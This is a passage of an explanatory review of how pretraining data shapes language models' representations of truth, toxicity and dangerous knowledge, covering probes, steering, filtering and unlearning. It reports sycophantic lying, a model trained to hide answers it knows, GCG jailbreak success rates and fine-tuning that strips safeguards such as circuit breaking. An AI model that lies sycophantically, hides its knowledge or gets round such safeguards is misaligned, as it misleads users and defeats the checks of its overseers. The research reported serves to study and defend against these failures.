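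If the model does not use the first statement, its best prediction gives Tokyo a probability of 0.505 and every other city 0.005. If it distinguishes true passages from false ones, it gives Tokyo a probability of 1 in a true passage and every city 0.01 in a false one.

| | Average loss, true passages | Average loss, false passages | Average loss, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first statement | 0.99 | 7.58 | 4.28 |
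| Uses the first statement | 0 | 6.64 | 3.32 |

Telling true from false saves 0.96 bits. The table simplifies slightly, since a random first answer would be correct once in a hundred passages and mislead the model. With many possible answers, the saving approaches

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of true passages. The saving is 1 bit when half the passages are true, 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are, and zero when all of them are. It is also zero if the false statements are scattered at random, because the first statement then says nothing about the second. On this account, a corpus gives a model a reason to represent truth only if it contains some falsehoods and they cluster together.

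### How a one-layer model does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention head on sequences like these and examined its weights. When the model reaches "Japan", the attention head has combined information from "France" and from the city that followed it. "France" contributes a prediction of Paris and subtracts the representation of France. The city contributes the country it belongs to and subtracts itself as a prediction. If all these contributions are equally strong, the sums are:

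- After "France, Paris": −France + France + Paris − Paris = 0
- After "France, Rome": −France + Italy + Paris − Rome

A true statement's contributions to the vector cancel out, while a false statement's leave a residue that makes the vector longer. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true statement, this amplifies what remains, including the prediction of Tokyo, so the model becomes more confident. After a false statement, the residue takes up much of the length, so the prediction is weaker. This difference in scale also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. Without normalisation, provably no linear probe could separate them at the position of the first answer.

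They then trained a version in which the model also learned its attention pattern and its representation of each word. The data had 512 subjects, and 99 per cent of sequences were true. Training had two phases. In the first, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and was confident of the correct second answer even after a false first one. In the second, after about 7,500 batches, a linear probe quite abruptly began to succeed, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. This order makes sense because a model cannot recognise a wrong capital before it has learned the right one. A higher share of true sequences delayed the second phase, which still occurred at 99.9 per cent but not at 100 per cent.

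"True" in these experiments means the answer that the corpus usually gives. A model trained this way would represent a widespread misconception as true.

### Signs of the same process in larger models

The theory predicts that false context should make a pretrained model less likely to give a correct answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations on true and false statements. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context.

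They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The last column shows how often a linear probe ranked a true context above a false one, where chance is 50 per cent.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe ranks true above false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 67% |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 80% |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 83% |

Memorisation and the truth signal rose together, with no abrupt second phase. The signal built up over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created it. The one-layer model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but it may form differently in large models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers some evidence that the direction depends on factual knowledge. The more facts a small language model could not produce, the further a single direction fell short of what a full linear probe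 could read.

### Arranging a corpus to sharpen a concept

Developers could run experiments based on these results. Merullo and colleagues propose adjusting the data so that chosen facts pass the frequency threshold. To give truth a clear representation, the theory suggests keeping some false text and grouping it together, instead of deleting it or scattering it through the corpus. Researchers have tested a related idea for toxic text. Grouping false text helps the model predict falsehoods, so it might also make the model more likely to continue a false passage with more falsehoods.

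No published study appears to have tried this for truthfulness when pretraining a model on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues came closest. They trained transformers of up to nine layers on short English statements about matters such as where people work, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. By the end of training, a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But every false statement had a false partner, so the experiment does not show whether the probe would still have worked if the falsehoods had been scattered. Each model also learned only one kind of fact, so we don't know whether a single direction would cover several kinds.

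In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random errors in the training data with those of errors that followed one consistent false rule. The data contained each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with all the wrong solutions that the data generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent when the errors were random, but 49 per cent when they followed the false rule, which means it had no preference for the truth in that case. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast.

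Clustering may therefore not be enough. If a corpus contains a coherent body of false claims, such as a conspiracy theory, a model can learn it as readily as the truth. Krestnikov measured only outputs, which leaves open whether the models represented the correct and false systems differently.

A model may also track what sounds true instead of what is true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this at many pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3. They gave the model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it about surprising ones, such as the true claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year. Accuracy rose and fell sharply between checkpoints, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

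Wen and colleagues suspect that the data in each stretch of training influence which behaviour a model adopts, but they tested this only with arithmetic. Their prompts contained sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, so the model could either work out the next sum or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 81 per cent to 0 and back to 82 within about 40 billion tokens of training. When they continued training from an intermediate checkpoint, data that had favoured real arithmetic in the original run kept the model doing arithmetic, while data that had favoured counting kept it counting. Nobody has reported the same experiment for truth, and Wen and colleagues did not examine the model's internals.

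### Readable does not mean used

Even if a corpus produced a clear truth direction, the model might not use it when generating output. This matters more for steering, which needs a direction that affects the output, than for monitoring, which needs only a direction that a probe can read reliably.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes on early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, rather than whether it is true. At layer 7, a direction that depends on negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, while a general truth direction explained about 10 per cent. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers that see only a statement's wording do little better than chance on most truth datasets, so surface wording cannot account for everything that probes find.

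Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far probes generalise in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, usually worked on others, such as logic or events in fiction. But they did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Part of this failure arises after pretraining. Probes trained on other kinds of truth ranked honest and sycophantic answers correctly 74 per cent of the time in the base model, but 62 per cent in the post-trained one.

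A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did detect sycophantic lying, so a general truth direction exists. But steering the model along that direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved its answers. This may explain why steering helped in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, where the direction came from statements about a single subject, the languages people speak.

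How researchers calculate a direction also matters. Suppose truth raises two activations by 1 each, but the second has four times the variance of the first for unrelated reasons. The best probe gives the second activation a quarter of the weight, so its direction is (1, 0.25). There is no reason to discount the noisy activation when steering, so the steering direction would be the full difference, (1, 1). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between the best probe and the plain difference in three models, adjusting the strength of each so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best probe was, in every model. A corpus that makes a concept easier to probe might therefore help less with steering,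 so an experiment on corpora would have to measure both.

A model may use information even when steering fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, probes could read from the activations whether an answer was correct, but adding a fixed vector did not correct the wrong ones. Erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model did use the information, but in a way that adding a fixed vector could not exploit.

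## Does removing toxic text make toxicity easier or harder to control?

Many developers remove toxic text, meaning text that is insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful, before pretraining. But a model trained on more of it might represent toxicity more clearly, which might make toxicity easier to suppress. Researchers have tested whether keeping some toxic text in the corpus helps.

### The case for filtering

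A language model learns to imitate its training text, so the obvious way to stop it producing abuse is to remove abuse from that text. In 2020, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings for models to complete. The three models they tested produced toxic text even from seemingly innocuous openings. According to *Garbage in, garbage out* (2020), an article from the university's Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, this can happen when only 4 per cent of the training data is highly toxic.

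Filtering remains common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a pipeline that removes sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities, but warns of its cost, errors and built-in cultural biases.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) documented some of these errors in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by running four filters on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. One filter was a list of sexual words that developers used to clean C4, a popular corpus of English web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 77 per cent of those about transgender people and 49 per cent of those about cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged sentences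 they read, although the sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning. The text that developers remove as toxic therefore only roughly matches the text that readers would call toxic.

### Recognising toxicity and producing it

Filtering also has a drawback when it works as intended. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. They scored documents with the Perspective API, which rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then measured how much toxic text each model produced and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table gives changes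 relative to the model trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Data left | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, with a smaller average loss in the model's ability to recognize toxicity. The loss was larger on difficult cases. On the hardest test, a round of hate speech designed to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Removing the least toxic documents, which makes the corpus more toxic, produced the best recognition.

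Strict filtering also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tasks by 2.7 per cent on average, perhaps only because it left less data. Recognition doesn't depend on toxic text alone, since a filter that kept text resembling books and Wikipedia made models slightly better at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. Longpre and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They recommended that developers prioritise recognition during pretraining, because other methods can curb toxic output later.

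### Measuring entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed an explanation in terms of feature directions. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, a model may represent toxicity with a direction that overlaps heavily with those of more common concepts. Steering the model away from toxicity then disturbs those concepts too. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

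*E*ᵢ = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

Each *v* is a feature direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value counts opposite directions as entangled too, because steering away from one feature pushes the model towards the other.

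Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spreads them evenly, with 60 degrees between any two lines, each feature has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If it instead places two of them at 80 and 100 degrees from the third, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two are now only 20 degrees apart and their entanglement rises to 0.94.

A result called the Welch bound limits how well any arrangement can do. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, the largest entanglement is at least

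√[(*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1) × *M*)]

For three features in two dimensions this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, which the even arrangement achieves.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers with four-dimensional activation vectors on sequences from three Markov chains. Each chain could produce four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They varied how much rarer one chain was than the other two and trained ten models on each mixture.

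Features from the common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the bound. At that level, steering 10 units along one direction can also move the model 8 units along another. When the third chain was very rare, its features were even more entangled. Adding data from that chain sharply reduced their entanglement, bringing it close to that of the other features but not below it.

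### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on mixtures of C4, which served as nearly clean text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, which served as nearly pure toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 per cent, from 0 to 25 per cent, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture.

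The researchers took 8,960 passages from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads to distinguish the two. Probes on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the model trained with none, but only by about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was clearer among the best heads, as the model with 4chan text had more heads whose probes were highly accurate. The best heads matter most for steering because the researchers intervened only on the top 30.

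Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst", "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". Both directions may therefore partly represent mentions of minority groups, and steering away from either direction could suppress harmless text about these groups. They did not test this.

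"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" describes toxicity as less entangled in the models trained on data that included 4chan, but it measures entanglement only in small transformers. In Olmo-1B, it measures how accurately probes detect toxicity, which is a different property because a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with many others.

### Toxicity before and after steering

The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They steered the models at three strengths. To measure damage to general ability, they recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text.

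| Method | ToxiGen, clean → 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean → 10% | Loss, clean → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |

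Without intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as proponents of filtering would expect. With steering or a simple prompt, it was less toxic than the clean model. At all three steering strengths, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest for the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity rose with larger shares of 4chan text but stayed below the clean model's.

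Comparing the two models at equal steering strength is not quite fair, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model whose training data included 4chan. Strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, which means it typically gave the correct next token 46 per cent less probability than before. The reduction for the clean model was 24 per cent. If a clearer toxicity direction meant less interference with other concepts, equal steering should have damaged the 4chan model less than the clean one.

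Comparing settings with similar loss is fairer. The 10 per cent model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, and the clean model under strong steering has a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 10 per cent model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it matches the clean model under medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts, at a lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). The benefit is therefore large on ToxiGen and modest on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues used the ToxiGen results to choose 10 per cent as the best share, which may make the gain on that benchmark look somewhat larger than it is.

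### Other ways to detoxify a model

Li and colleagues compared their approach with four alternatives applied to clean models or to labelled training text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other two, MEDA and INST, label training text by its toxicity and then prompt the model with the label for harmless text.

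| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% 4chan text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |

Weak steering of the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text gave the lowest toxicity and the lowest loss in this comparison. Part of the advantage comes from the 4chan text itself, because it also helped some of the other methods. With the same share of 4chan text, DPO brought toxicity down to 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, while supervised fine-tuning improved by only about two points on either benchmark. The text can therefore help without steering, but only if the developer applies another method that exploits it.

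They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 per cent for the 10 per cent model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests, so it could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10 per cent model more, which might have made it worse at writing harmful answers as well as harmless ones.

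### Is toxicity the cause?

4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are short and conversational, use slang, and return to the same few subjects. Adding them also lengthened training. Any of these factors could have changed the probes or the effects of steering. Li and colleagues did not train models on C4 plus the same amount of text from a polite forum, which would have been the natural control.

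In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) removed toxic sentences from a 100-million-word corpus and compared the effect with that of removing an equal amount of other text. Filtering out the toxic sentences reduced the models' preference for stereotyped statements and slightly lowered their performance. This supports the usual case for filtering, but the study measured bias in small models and did not test whether filtering made toxicity harder to suppress later.

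Scale is another reason for doubt. The 10 per cent model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. That would be less than 0.04 per cent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and an ordinary filter could easily miss it. If the number of examples matters more than their share, as Merullo and colleagues found for facts, a large filtered corpus may already contain enough toxic text for a model to form a clear representation of toxicity. If the share matters more, because concepts compete for limited room in the activation space, the remaining text may be too little. The Olmo-1B experiments cannot separate these two effects, because the number and the share rose together.

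Some evidence suggests that larger models represent toxicity well enough without added toxic text. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 already separated toxic from harmless inputs, and that fine-tuning widened the separation. A developer might therefore sharpen the representation after pretraining, without first making the base model more toxic. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives some support for keeping toxic text, because it found that large, well-trained models benefit from text that filters would normally reject, but it studied low-quality text rather than toxic text.

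### How far developers can rely on steering

Later research supports the general idea that how a model represents a concept limits how well it can be steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of opposing concepts and found that steering worked better on pairs that were easier to read linearly in a form aligned with the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompts used to calculate a steering direction did not make steering reliable, and attributes the problem mainly to how the model represents the behaviour. If so, changing the pretraining data could help where a better steering method would not, but neither study tested this.

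Steering may still be a weak basis for a safety plan. *Steerable by Design* (2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which steering vectors did poorly compared with prompting and fine-tuning. Castillo, Liu and colleagues instead gave a 3-billion-parameter model a separate input for control signals from the start of pretraining. The model responded to these signals more strongly than comparable open models responded to prompts or steering, and it kept following them under attacks that defeated the other methods.

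The risk also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can run the base model without steering, and that model is more toxic than one trained on filtered text. DPO changes the parameters themselves, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that it bypasses the mechanism for toxic output without removing it, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can undo much of its effect.

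Filtering doesn't guarantee safe outputs either. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, models trained on data with no detected unsafe images still produced some unsafe ones. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe outputs. But filtering did not noticeably reduce the quality of these models' images.

### Why toxicity may differ from other content

No published study appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a larger model or with a better control. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the view that toxic text helps models represent bad outputs, citing work by Maini and colleagues in which training only on safe text did not give the safest model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) supports changing the data instead. Models trained on detoxified versions of toxic text used fewer toxic words, but they also gave somewhat shorter answers to toxic prompts.

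*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) comes closest to refuting the idea that a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse it reliably. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. If the idea were right, the filtered models should have done worse.

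The filtering method affected how well models learned to refuse medical questions but not ordinary ones. A model trained with individual medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. A model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

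Rathi and Radford explain that refusing medical questions only requires a model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Their linear probe results fit this explanation. In filtered models, probes could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic text is different because it mostly combines words that the model has also seen in harmless text, so unfamiliarity is a poor guide to toxicity.

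On this account, filtering works well for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as the weapons knowledge that EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed with little effect on most benchmarks. Deception has no such vocabulary, since a lie can use the same words as a true statement. A model trained on a corpus with fewer lies might therefore be worse at recognising them, as Longpre and colleagues found for toxicity, but nobody has tested this.

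## Does removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus keep it out of the model?

A model can fail to answer a question about weapons because it never learned the answer or because post-training trained it not to give it. The outputs may look the same, but the difference matters once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then train the model further and recover the suppressed knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. Developers who filter the pretraining corpus hope to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

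### Hidden or missing

If a model has learned an answer but doesn't give it, its activations should still distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, and a little fine-tuning should restore it. Even a good probe should find no such distinction in a model that never learned the answer, and fine-tuning has to teach that model the subject from the beginning.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked for this difference with multiple-choice questions. Using questions the model normally gets right, Dingeto calculated the average difference between its activations on correct and incorrect options. On a new question, the method selects the option whose activation points furthest in that direction. In a 9-billion-parameter model trained to answer wrongly on purpose, it found the correct option for 85 per cent of the questions whose answers the model was hiding and 30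 per cent of those whose answers it had never learned. Guessing would find 25 per cent. After unlearning, a type of post-training that tries to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model, the figure fell to the same level as for questions whose answers the model had never learned.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that decoders could recover supposedly forgotten content even where linear probes had suggested that unlearning worked. They trained a decoder on each layer's activations to write out answers to questions, then tested it on other questions. When asked what year a television presenter hosted a certain party, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end.

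Reisizadeh and colleagues also show mathematically how an answer can be present without affecting the output. A model's last step multiplies the activation vector *h* by a matrix *W* to give every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose that for some direction *v*

*Wv* = (*c*, *c*, *c*, …)

Moving *h* along *v* then adds the same amount to every score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. A model could therefore encode an answer along *v* without changing what it writes.

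A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is missing, because a better probe might find it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) suggests that the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on a corpus that provably excludes the subject. A model trained on filtered data comes close, although every filter misses some text on the subject.

### Filtering whole documents

The largest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tried to remove biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filter had two stages:

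1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks, which was the case for about 92 per cent of them.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it rated as probably unsafe.

Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The strong filter removed everything the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier, which was about 8 per cent of pretraining documents and 9 per cent of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier at midtraining, where it removed 5 per cent. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so some of the remaining text appeared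 twice in the filtered models' training data.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark with four options per question. The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each answer without seeing the list of options. When they could see the list, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles activations when the target subject comes up. The researchers saw no decline in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

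The safeguards differed much more under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, while attackers have consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has and filtering keeps the model from learning it, since training on unrelated articles can disrupt a safeguard without teaching the missing biology.

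O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given a passage. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find and use the information that was removed from its corpus.

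Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced it so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Because guessing gives 25 per cent, they measured how much of the margin above guessing remained:

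(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering led to a reported 33 per cent relative reduction in dangerous knowledge, while scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is a weak test of how much filtering can remove. The researchers also did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

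They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Their most accurate classifier was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check, the harmful-knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the artificial documents used to test the classifiers differed too much from real web text.

### Filtering individual tokens

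Dangerous material can also appear in short passages of otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French even though its corpus contained only scattered French phrases in English pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous passages or discard a lot of useful text with them.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine but keep biology, a related subject. They first labelled a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features that people can interpret. They found 600 medical features and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then marked neighbouring tokens that had some medical activation, so that the labels would cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Finally, they trained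 a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the full corpus.

The experiments tested two ways of filtering the marked tokens. Masking keeps the tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

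An unfiltered model would need only about one 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but largely kept their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine.

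This trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, but heavier filtering lowered performance on all subjects. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents produced only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels.

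### Confining knowledge to reserved weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep the dangerous text in the corpus but control which weights learn from it. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat text in three ways:

- Text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently labelled harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
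- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before this step for trusted users, such as medical researchers.

The method is meant to work with imperfect labels, which are common. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. With ordinary filtering, the model learns from every hazardous document the classifier misses. If the developer reserves weights for the subject instead, the labelled examples first make those weights specialise in it. Unlabelled text on the subject then mostly updates the same weights, so when the developer deletes them, the model also loses most of what it learned from that text.

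Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. Filtering would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training data, with their full effect. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

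To remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for the subject. At equal performance on other subjects, this model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two document filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent. The models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the researchers measured only how well they predicted text.

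### How quickly the knowledge returns

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it.

The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting text on that subject. For unlearning, both studies used RMU, which pushes activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector.

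| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 13 million | 0.15 million, on an already filtered model |
| Document filtering | 85 million, or 92 million with related subjects removed | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
| Reserved weights | 92 million | – |
| Filtering with suppression | – | 2.09 million |

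The two columns are not directly comparable because the corpora, subjects and fine-tuning differ. 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of one book, which is too little to teach a model medicine, so the filtered model in the second column may have caught up mainly by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers, or by drawing on medical passages the document filter had missed. A question-answering test, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, is less sensitive to style.

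Slow relearning alone doesn't show whether knowledge is missing or just hard to reach, either. The suppressed model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered one, even though both had learned from the same filtered corpus. The extra resistance must come from the suppression steps, which actively work against the subject as well as leaving it out. That resistance is still useful to a developer.

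### What researchers have measured inside

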